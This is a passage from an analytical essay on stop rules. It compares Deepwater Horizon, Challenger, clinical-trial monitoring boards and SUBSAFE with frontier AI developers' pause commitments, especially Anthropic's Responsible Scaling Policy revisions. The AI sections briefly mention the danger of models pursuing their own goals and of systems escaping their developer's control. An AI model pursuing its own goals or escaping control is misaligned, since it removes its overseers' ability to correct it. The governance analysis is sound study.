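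No written standard required the crew to accept the first reading. Federal rules did not require the test, no industry standard explained how to interpret it, and BP had not told the people on the rig what result would count as a pass or what to do if two gauges disagreed. BP's plan of 12 April had left the test out. BP's supervisors on the rig first saw the final procedure at 10:43 on the morning of the test, and the National Commission found no evidence that anyone had formally assessed the risks of these late changes.

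A failed test would have meant days of repairs, costing about $1 million a day. This may have made people more willing to accept the bladder effect as an explanation, but probably no one knowingly traded safety for money, since the people reading the gauges were on the rig and in danger themselves. The *Chief Counsel's Report* puts more weight on poor training, confusing instructions and BP's failure to check whether saving time increased the danger.

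### Years of drift and one evening's mistake

On both projects, people accepted an explanation because it fit the reading they had, without asking what else would have to be true if it were correct. When pressure in Deepwater Horizon's kill line stayed at zero, or a shuttle O-ring eroded far more than the calculated maximum, they explained the contradiction separately and kept the original theory.

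The rig crew made their mistake within a few hours, and a short written rule might have prevented it. A rule such as "Any pressure on either pipe is a failure, and nobody continues without calling an engineer on shore" would have made it much harder to explain the pressure away as the bladder effect. BP could have written this rule weeks earlier with little effort.

NASA's problem was harder to fix this way because the agency already had written rules. It waived the requirement for a backup in 1983 and the launch constraint in 1985, and Mulloy reinterpreted the 40°F limit the night before the launch. A further limit might also have been waived or reinterpreted, as long as the project's own managers judged each new case of damage against the last one they had accepted. The second Shuttle flight had already failed when judged against the original design, in which hot gas never reached the rings.

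## How competition affects AI developers' commitments to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, openly rewrote its pause rule before having to decide whether to obey it. Its main stated reason was that other developers would continue if it stopped. NASA's managers, by contrast, kept their written rules for the booster joints and bypassed them one flight at a time.

### From pausing to reporting

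Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, was the first frontier safety framework from any developer. Its AI Safety Levels required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of models, or delay their release, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming a British government proposal, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable part.

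Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in response to competitors, and Anthropic later widened this exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, traces the exception's history, though the views are their own. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

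The company also adjusted some limits as its models approached them. In May 2025, the same month it activated its level 3 safeguards, it narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and few employees could steal one. That is plausible, but the company made the change just as the standard was about to apply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began by calling itself a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

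Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Required if safeguards are inadequate, with an exception for competitors | Required only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Stricter safeguards for future models | Required of Anthropic | Mostly recommended to the whole industry |
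| First threshold for automating AI research | A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | A model that could fit two years of AI progress into one |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do, but its safety goals are not binding. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing the risks it creates with those other developers already impose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. This approval resembles a waiver because identifiable people must approve the decision.

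Anthropic removed the old research threshold when its models were close to crossing it. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, the company had said that its newest model did not cross the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the danger of models pursuing their own goals, a much lighter requirement than a pause. Anthropic published a report on that danger anyway.

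Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Its website still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December 2026. The research threshold now applies if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic admits this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### What Anthropic still promises about competitors

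An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the two situations in which the company must still delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the research threshold.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must then delay until, as far as it can tell, its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

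Anthropic's third promise is to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, though it will not necessarily delay.

This leaves out the case that prompted the rewrite, in which several developers are closely matched and at least one is careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case. It also has no duty to delay when it can't tell how far ahead it is or how careful its rivals are, because both duties depend on good evidence. Whoever wants the delay therefore has to prove that it is required, and the evidence they need is mostly inside other companies.

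In April, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. The company called this a clarification, which seems fair, since it had always been free to pause.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

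Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite at Anthropic, gives the fullest defence. Speaking for himself, he adds three points in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026).

Karnofsky argues that Anthropic could not have met a requirement of its old policy in time. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and people generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves by then. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to achieve that so quickly without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down about as much. Anthropic (2026) cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security for AI models is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

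Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would alert anyone to danger. Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the biological risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this "grey zone" to last a long time, and thinks that a company that paused during it would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

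Finally, he says the commitment put pressure on the people assessing the models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

This last point is unusually direct evidence of the pressure to reinterpret a warning, and he is probably right that removing the penalty makes assessments more honest. On the pump rig, nobody would have a reason to blame the sensor if 120°C no longer meant stopping, but the pump would then keep running however hot the bearing got. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Chris Painter of METR, who worries that without clear thresholds the danger could rise slowly, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The new policy also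 creates its own distortion, because a company that justifies its risks by pointing to its rivals has a reason to make them look bad.

### Two developers and two tables

A small example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a careful developer and a less careful rival each choose whether to pause. If both continue, the careful developer adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and the rival adds 6. The careful developer counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 points and gains 2 points by continuing. Each cell of the table gives the total risk, then the careful developer's average result in points.

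If the rival behaves the same way whatever the careful developer does, the results are:

| | Rival continues | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful developer continues** | 10% (−8) | 4% (−2) |
| **Careful developer pauses** | 6% (−6) | 0% (0) |

An unconditional commitment to pause makes sense here, because the careful developer does better by pausing whatever the rival does (−6 rather than −8, or 0 rather than −2).

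Now suppose that when the careful developer pauses alone, the rival takes the lead, cuts corners and has no safety research to copy, which doubles the rival's risk to 12%.

| | Rival continues | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful developer continues** | 10% (−8) | 4% (−2) |
| **Careful developer pauses** | 12% (−12) | 0% (0) |

The careful developer should now pause only if its rival does, which is roughly the approach in Anthropic's appendix. Only the result of pausing alone has changed. In general, pausing alone lowers the total risk if it raises the rival's risk by less than the risk the careful developer was contributing, which is 4 points in this example.

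Anthropic believes the second table is closer to the truth. Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but they think a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the risks seriously and could have prompted others to act. If so, a lone pause might even reduce the rival's risk, though nobody has measured any of these effects.

How much influence a developer loses by pausing probably depends on how long the pause lasts. A rival can't gain much of a lead in a few weeks, but a developer that paused for three years might have little influence left. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger against the open-ended pause that Karnofsky feared than against a short one. The company could have kept an unconditional duty to pause for a limited time, but it removed the general duty altogether.

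If continuing is worth 5 points to the careful developer instead of 2, it scores better by continuing (−5) than by pausing (−6) even in the first table, although pausing would cut the total risk from 10% to 6%. Self-interest then gives the developer a strong motive to believe that the second table describes its situation.

Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He therefore rejects the common description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer that both stop but each gains by continuing. Suppose such a company gains 8 points by continuing and believes the risks are a tenth of their true size. It expects 7 points if both continue and nothing if both pause, so it has no reason to make a deal. If it accepted the full risks, it would expect −2 if both continued and would prefer that both pause. Better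 evidence about the danger could therefore make an agreement possible, but Anthropic says it has struggled to produce such evidence.

### Whether it was ever a commitment

Critics of the rewrite mostly accept that pausing alone indefinitely would have been unwise, but they complain that Anthropic benefited from a promise it did not keep. Oliver Habryka, quoted by Mowshowitz, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks the policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that it should answer for breaking its word. A commenter on Karnofsky's post argues that nobody has committed to pausing under some condition if they "can simply change the commitment any time".

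Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that he never expected such policies to bring about a substantial voluntary pause. He accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, says in a passage Mowshowitz reproduces that many employees, himself included, presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. He also recalls that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025, over a year before the change. The company reissued its public commitment in the meantime.

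Karnofsky credits Anthropic's old policy with getting many departments to cooperate on filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, although the filters cost money and sometimes annoyed customers. The policy was strong enough to make the company accept these drawbacks, but nobody tested whether it could make the company give up its competitive position.

Anthropic dropped the commitment when its leaders expected it to bind fairly soon, so the charge that it did so once the commitment began to bind is slightly wrong about the timing. Changing it early and openly was better than doing so on the eve of a release, and Mowshowitz and the GovAI analysis both credit Anthropic for that. But Anthropic changed the rule largely because stopping would put it at too great a disadvantage and, in its view, achieve too little. It did not claim to have learned that the models were safer than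 it had thought. Stopping always puts a leading developer at a serious disadvantage, so the same reasoning could defeat almost any promise to stop while competitors continue.

Mowshowitz also notes that the old exception applied when someone else reached a dangerous threshold first, whereas the new policy lets Anthropic reach it first unless it has a clear lead. He expects the behaviour of rivals to become an all-purpose excuse, but has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

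### OpenAI's clause and the other frameworks

OpenAI had already made its requirements depend on competitors. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, it may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce that it is relaxing them and keep them more protective than the other developer's.

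This reasoning works best for misuse. Someone who wants help making a weapon needs only one unguarded model, so a second adds little danger if the first is just as capable. The reasoning works less well for accidents, because each additional system that escapes its developer's control could do more damage. The clause also becomes a problem if every developer adopts it, because the least careful one would then set the standard and the others would need to be only slightly better.

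*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by Stelling, Murray and colleagues in December 2025, found that almost all of the twelve companies it assessed had failed to specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause development. The paper scored each company's framework against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, covering how the company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%.

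This fits with METR's finding that eight of the twelve had conditions for halting development, because a company can promise, without specifying a level of ability, to stop if it can't make a model safe. The scores measure companies' written commitments, not whether they would keep them. They also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which replaced the scored version less than three months later.

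### Calls to slow down in late 2026

Semafor reported that by early 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that developers must "pace the frontier", and rival chief executives agreed.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, summarises the plan as three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others. That step lets outsiders see what a company is doing but does not limit its speed, and the other two depend on governments. A rival that endorsed the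 plan was therefore not accepting any limit on its own pace. In the terms of the second table, each company was saying that it would like everyone to slow down, without committing to slow down first.

In October Anthropic promised to produce a policy framework by 15 January 2027 on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In the November essay Amodei proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. But he said the industry needed to slow down enough to be safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

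On 30 November, Anthropic unilaterally delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, including those against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A company can continue its research while it delays a release, so this gives rivals much less of an opening than a halt to training would.

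Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's share price rose on news of the pause. This is mild evidence against the fear that investors will punish any pause, although they may have been reacting to something else, and the pause was only six weeks long. Nolan adds that Anthropic was facing growing criticism from people concerned about AI safety, so continuing would also have hurt its reputation.

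The delay shows that a leading developer can pause briefly without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But Amodei presented Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary, and the company can end the delay whenever it decides its safeguards are good enough.

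## Fixing the stop rule before the results are known

A stop rule is easiest to write honestly before the work begins, when nobody has a bad result to explain away. But an early rule gives little protection if the people who wrote it can change it later, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment. Psychologists have tested what else helps people abandon failing projects, and clinical researchers have developed a working system for stopping failing trials.

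### Targets set in advance

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared six ways to get people to stop funding a losing course of action. *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment* (Pala, Vriens and Vennix) describes these techniques and their effects.

| Technique | What participants did or heard | Effect after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough analysis | They listed the advantages and disadvantages of each option | No clear reduction |
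| Minimum targets | They set results below which they would change policy | Invested less |
| Reduced threat | They heard that a bad outcome would not reflect badly on them | Invested less |
| Test of ability | They heard that their decisions were a reliable sign of their ability | Not among the effective techniques |
| Judged on process | They heard that others would evaluate how they made the decision | Invested less |
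| Judged on outcome | They heard that others would evaluate how well their first investment did | More committed |

Thorough analysis may have done so little because someone who wants to continue can easily list many advantages. A minimum target leaves less room for this, because a result either reaches it or doesn't.

The findings on accountability now look doubtful. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt to replicate them, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, which failed. They ran two experiments, the second with a stronger manipulation and more participants. Whether people expected others to judge their process or their outcome made no difference in either experiment. They did not retest minimum targets.

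Who sets the target may matter a good deal. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested five decision aids on senior executives who had launched a failing product. Rules that the executives set for themselves at launch did little to reduce their commitment, and neither did better information. Bringing in a new person to make the decision worked best, followed closely by a rule that someone else had fixed in advance. None of the five removed the bias completely. The result for self-made rules is in tension with Simonson and Staw's, since their participants also set their own targets. The executives' own rules may have had little effect because people feel free to reinterpret a rule they wrote themselves.

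A fixed target can even encourage people to continue when they miss it narrowly. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave MBA students a case about a company whose new valve had captured 23.75% of its market and was losing ground. Among students who read that the product had to hold at least 25%, 72.6% chose to continue, compared with 50.8% of those given no minimum. Students with a minimum viewed the 23.75% share less negatively, apparently because they compared it with 25% instead of the company's original, higher goal. The minimum had the largest effect among students not responsible for the launch, raising the share who continued from 35.5% to 68.8%.

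In a second version, the case stated that the company should end the project if its share fell below 10%, and the share was 9.5%. Again 60% of those with the rule continued, against 43% of those without it, though this difference could be due to chance. Liang did not test results far below the limit, where a rule may work much better. But a bearing at 123°C with a limit of 120°C is also a narrow miss, so whoever writes the limit should state that even a small excess counts.

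### Who watches a clinical trial

In a large drug trial, researchers assign patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison treatment. Often neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which, so that their hopes can't influence the results. But if the drug is killing people, the doctors may see only scattered deaths among patients who were already ill.

Clinical trials deal with this through a data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board, a small group of outside experts who see the results for each treatment group while the trial is still running. The members are usually doctors and at least one statistician. They should not represent the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial), own shares in it, or treat patients in the trial. The sponsor pays them ordinary consultants' fees. These rules sometimes fail. After the drug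 company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, it emerged that the chair of the committee for an important trial had a financial interest in Merck.

A committee typically meets the sponsor's staff first to discuss practical matters such as recruitment, and then reviews the results alone. The protocol for one current trial, *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, provides for a committee of two clinicians and a statistician from other hospitals or departments. They meet after 40, 100 and 200 patients have completed the trial. The trial's steering committee never sees the interim results, only the recommendation to continue or stop.

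This secrecy protects the trial from bias and also makes the stop rule harder to override. NASA's managers saw each new case of O-ring damage as it arrived and adjusted to it. A steering committee that is told twice to continue and then to stop hasn't watched the results worsen, so it has had no chance to get used to them.

### Why repeated looks mislead

The committee's own difficulty is that the more often it looks, the more likely it is to see a difference that is only chance. Statisticians measure a difference between two groups with

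z = difference between the groups / standard error of that difference,

where the standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. If the treatments are equally good, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. A researcher who looks once and calls anything outside that range a real effect will therefore be wrong in 5% of trials of a useless drug.

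An experimenter who checks the results five times at equal intervals, and stops as soon as z passes 1.96, will wrongly find an effect in about 14% of tests where there is none. Each look adds another chance of a false positive. The rate is lower than the 23% expected from five independent looks (1 − 0.95⁵) because each look includes the data from the earlier ones. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports simulations in which the error rate rose above 8% with two looks and above 11% with four.

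O'Brien–Fleming boundaries correct this by demanding much stronger evidence early on. With K equally spaced looks, the critical value at look k is

c × √(K / k),

where statisticians choose c to keep the total error rate at 5%. For five looks, c is about 2.04.

| Look | Share of data | z must exceed | Equivalent single-look level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.12% |
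| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

Suppose a trial plans to enrol 2,000 patients, half of them on a new drug. At the second look, each group has 400 patients. Sixty have died on the old treatment and 40 on the new one. The death rates are 15% and 10%, a difference of 5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is about 2.34 points, so z is 5 / 2.34, or 2.14. Someone checking the results informally would conclude that the drug saves lives. But the stopping boundary at this look is 3.23, so the trial continues.

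If the death rates stay the same, z reaches 2.62 at the third look, just short of the 2.63 required. At the fourth look it reaches 3.02, above the required 2.28, so the committee has grounds to stop. Waiting for two more looks makes it much less likely that patients will spend years taking a drug that only seemed to work.

The method requires few extra patients. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the protocol for a trial of when to start dialysis in intensive care, planned two interim analyses and a final one using O'Brien–Fleming levels. This raised the required number of patients from 546 to 560.

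Other boundaries distribute the risk of error differently. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* compares the O'Brien–Fleming boundary with the Pocock boundary, which uses the same critical value at every look (2.41 for five looks). This makes it easier to stop early, but a trial that ends with a z of 2.2 counts as a failure, although it would have succeeded under O'Brien–Fleming. Researchers must therefore choose the boundary before they see any data, or they could pick whichever one suits the result.

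They also need to fix in advance which result they will analyse. At a public meeting about these committees, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described a trial that had been published in a leading medical journal as showing a reduction in deaths. The reported probability that chance alone would produce such a difference was 1.2%. When the agency went back to the original plan, as far as it could make it out, that probability was 60%. The FDA asked for a second trial, and that trial stopped under its own safety rule.

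### Less evidence for harm than for benefit

Committees usually recommend stopping a trial for harm on weaker evidence than they would want for benefit, because volunteers may die if a harmful trial continues. Wrongly stopping a trial for harm may mean losing a useful new drug, but patients can still have the existing treatment.

Stopping a trial early for benefit affects many more people than those in the trial, since doctors may then prescribe the drug for years. Doctors also need to know about side effects, which can take longer to appear than the benefit. In an editorial in the medical journal JAMA, Pocock (2005) points to the need for safety evidence, often from at least two trials that reach their planned size and length.

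The burden of proof therefore depends on the direction of the result. Anyone who wants to stop because the drug works has to prove that it does, but if deaths are accumulating on the new drug, those who want to continue have to justify giving it to more patients. Stopping for harm still requires a threshold, because when a trial has had only ten deaths, seven or more will quite often be on the new drug by chance.

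### Torcetrapib

In 2006 the drug company Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, which raises HDL ("good") cholesterol. Pfizer hoped to sell it combined with Lipitor, its existing cholesterol drug and the world's best-selling medicine. Lipitor had $13 billion in annual sales, but its patent could expire as early as 2010. Berenson (2006), in *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer*, put Pfizer's investment in torcetrapib at nearly $1 billion, while CBS News reported about $800 million. Pfizer expected the drug to bring in several billion dollars a year. A cardiologist who had led an earlier trial told Berenson that if it had worked, it would probably have been "the largest-selling pharmaceutical in history".

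The main trial, ILLUMINATE, compared torcetrapib plus Lipitor with Lipitor alone in 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. An independent board reviewed deaths and other major events every month. Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006) reports that the board had a rule, fixed in advance, to act if a difference in deaths as large as the one observed had only a 1% probability of arising by chance.

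In late October the board completed a full quarterly review and said the trial could continue. On Thursday 30 November, Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, told investors that torcetrapib could be among the most important developments in heart disease for decades. The next day the board counted 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among those not taking it.

The groups were almost the same size, so z is roughly the difference in deaths divided by the square root of the total, or 31 / √133 = 2.69. Chance would produce a gap that large about 0.7% of the time, which is just within the board's limit. The trial was about a third of the way through its planned follow-up. At that stage, an O'Brien–Fleming boundary with five looks would have required a z above 3.23, so the trial would have continued under the usual standard for benefit.

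According to Berenson, the board telephoned on Friday evening to recommend stopping. Pfizer's chief scientist heard at 7 a.m. on Saturday, and by 8 a.m. the senior executives were on a conference call. Less than three hours later they decided to end the trial. That afternoon the company began telling more than 100 hospitals and clinics to take patients off the drug, and shortly after 9 p.m. it announced that it had abandoned torcetrapib. The next trading day, Pfizer's shares fell 11%, which took $21 billion off the company's value (The New York Sun's *Pfizer Shares Fall 11% on Failure Of Cholesterol Drug*).

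The full results supported the decision. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) found that the drug raised HDL by 72%, as Pfizer had hoped, but increased the risk of death by 58% and of major cardiovascular events by 25%. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* puts the absolute increase in deaths at 0.4 percentage points, or about one extra death for every 250 patients, which a doctor treating a few dozen of them could not have noticed.

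### Why this stop held

Pfizer had been less cautious about the evidence it could see for itself. In October it released early results from other patients showing that torcetrapib raised blood pressure slightly, which is a bad sign in a heart drug. The company called the results a "very early snapshot" and said they did not change the drug's prospects. It could not do the same with the deaths, because only the board had access to that data. In the company's announcement (Pfizer, 2006), the chairman of the trial's steering committee said he and his colleagues had believed the trial was going as expected. They received the news all at once, from people who had no reason to soften it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Pfizer, since a small rise in blood pressure is much weaker evidence than 31 extra deaths.

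The trial's design also made the deaths hard to attribute to anything but the drug. Many of the patients had heart disease, so without a comparison group someone could have blamed their illness. But the patients taking only Lipitor were just as ill, and fewer of them died. They also had fewer cases of heart failure and other problems. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had no second well for comparison, and they could blame the pressure on a "bladder effect".

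Stopping also cost Pfizer less than it might appear. The $1 billion had already been spent, and the board had concluded that the figures could not turn in torcetrapib's favour. Since the trial was meant to show that the drug prevented deaths and heart problems, Pfizer had almost nothing to gain by continuing. Most of the $21 billion fall in value came from the news that the drug did not work, and continuing would only have delayed it. The case is therefore good evidence that a monitoring board can deliver bad news quickly and in a form that executives accept, but much weaker evidence about what a company would do if it could still make a great deal of money by continuing.

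### When the committee's advice is not enough

Pfizer, not the board, ended the trial. Monitoring committees usually cannot stop a trial themselves, and a sponsor can reject their advice. Some protocols make this harder to do quietly. *Comparing the efficacy of a web-assisted calprotectin-based treatment algorithm (IBD-live)*, the protocol for a trial in teenagers with inflammatory bowel disease, requires a sponsor that does not fully follow the advice to send it, with a written explanation, to the medical ethics committee, which is outside the project.

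The boundaries are also guidelines, so a committee can recommend stopping before a result reaches one. This discretion is valuable when a treatment may be harming patients. If a board waited for deaths alone to pass the 1% level while heart failure and other serious problems were also increasing, it could leave patients on a dangerous drug for months.

Sponsors can also stop trials for commercial reasons, such as a rival's success or a shortage of money. Such a stop may have nothing to do with safety, and it leaves the trial's question unanswered after volunteers have taken a risk. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, asks researchers to explain their interim analyses and stopping guidelines, which helps readers judge whether a stop was planned or made for convenience. In 48 of 143 trials that had stopped early for benefit by the mid-2000s, researchers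 did not report whether a stopping rule had informed the decision. Pocock agreed that such omissions needed correcting.

Trials that stop early for benefit also tend to exaggerate it. In the example with 2,000 patients, the drug cuts deaths by a third, from 60 to 40 in every 400. To pass the boundary of 3.23 at the second look, the observed reduction would have to be about half. So the trial can stop at that look only if chance has made the drug appear considerably better than it is. The 143 trials fit this pattern. Their median reported reduction in risk was 47%, and trials with fewer events reported larger effects.

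I.M. Matters' *When trials are cut short, who benefits?* (2009) reports that doctors disagree about stopping trials early. Some worry that exaggerated results reach patients before anyone knows all the effects of a treatment. Others answer that it is unethical to keep giving people an inferior treatment just to measure the better one more precisely. A strict early boundary is a reasonable compromise, since it allows a stop when the benefit is overwhelming and otherwise makes researchers wait. Stopping early for harm can exaggerate results in the same way, so torcetrapib may have been less deadly than the 58% figure suggests. The plausible range in Barter and colleagues' analysis ran from 14% to 119%, and even a 14% increase in deaths would be enough reason to abandon a drug meant to prevent them.

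### A danger nobody had predicted

Pala and colleagues object that fixing a stopping condition beforehand leads people to watch the chosen number instead of finding out what is going wrong. The problem is most serious when the danger is new, because whoever wrote the rule had to guess what to measure.

Among patients taking torcetrapib, those whose blood pressure rose more were less likely to die than those whose pressure rose less. Researchers had expected the rise in blood pressure to explain part of the increase in deaths, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). A rule that took patients off the drug when their blood pressure passed some limit would have removed many of the wrong people. Barter and colleagues could not establish how the drug caused the deaths, and in 2025 researchers were still using blood samples from the trial to study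 whether anyone could have forecast the harm (*Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*).

The board's rule worked because it counted deaths from any cause, so nobody had to know the mechanism in advance. A trial can do this because it exposes thousands of people to a small added risk and can stop after a few dozen extra deaths. NASA could not base its limit on deaths, so it had to set limits on things like erosion and temperature, which meant predicting how a disaster would begin.

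## Separating safety decisions from schedule and budget

Separation of duties gives safety decisions to people who do not answer for schedule, budget or revenue. It is meant to let an organisation use expert knowledge without the pressure to deliver on time. A drug trial's monitoring board needs little more than a count of deaths in each group, but deciding whether a submarine can safely dive requires someone who understands thousands of pipe joints, and most of the people who do are trying to deliver the submarine on schedule.

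An organisation can separate safety decisions from schedule and budget on paper and change very little. Suppose the company with the pump rig appoints a safety engineer. If she reports to the test manager, he can overrule her. If she reports to someone else but his project pays for her time, he can cut her hours. If her next job depends on his recommendation, she has a reason to agree with him. If she sees only the readings he forwards, she can't tell whether the sensor is faulty. And if he can still sign waivers, he can keep the pump running over her objections. To be effective, the separation has to cover the reporting line, the budget, careers, information and the right to refuse a waiver. The same tests apply to the safety bodies that AI developers have set up.

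### The Navy after Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the US submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. Nobody knows the exact cause. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told Congress that the Navy thinks a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, spray caused short circuits that shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the system that should have blown the water out of the ballast tanks.

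Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the suspect type. During its last shipyard visit, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the vessel. They found that 14% were substandard. At that rate, the submarine had more than 400 bad joints when it went back to sea.

Two months after the sinking, the Navy created a programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only keeping water out of a submarine and bringing the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor, and SUBSAFE does not assess whether the submarine can complete its mission. This narrow scope probably makes the rules easier to enforce, because everyone can see what each rule is for.

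Under SUBSAFE, the Navy certifies a submarine using "objective quality evidence", such as weld records and pressure-test results signed by the workers. If a record is missing, the Navy can't certify the work, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". The burden of proof therefore falls on the people who want to sail. Before Challenger's launch, by contrast, engineers were trying to prove that a motor would fail.

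Three groups share responsibility. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule. A technical authority, whose experts hold formal warrants for their fields, sets the standards and decides whether to approve waivers. A safety and quality office audits everyone's compliance. Before sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence and attests that the submarine is safe, with the other two groups in the room. Any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. The head of submarine programmes gives the final signature for a new submarine, so the protection comes from these vetoes rather than from an independent signatory.

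The value of three vetoes depends on how independent they are. If each group would notice a dangerous fault 70% of the time and they check separately, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If they all rely on the programme manager's summary, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the chance could be close to 30%. Vetoes also delay sound submarines. If each group independently objects to 5% of them, about 14% will face at least one unnecessary delay.

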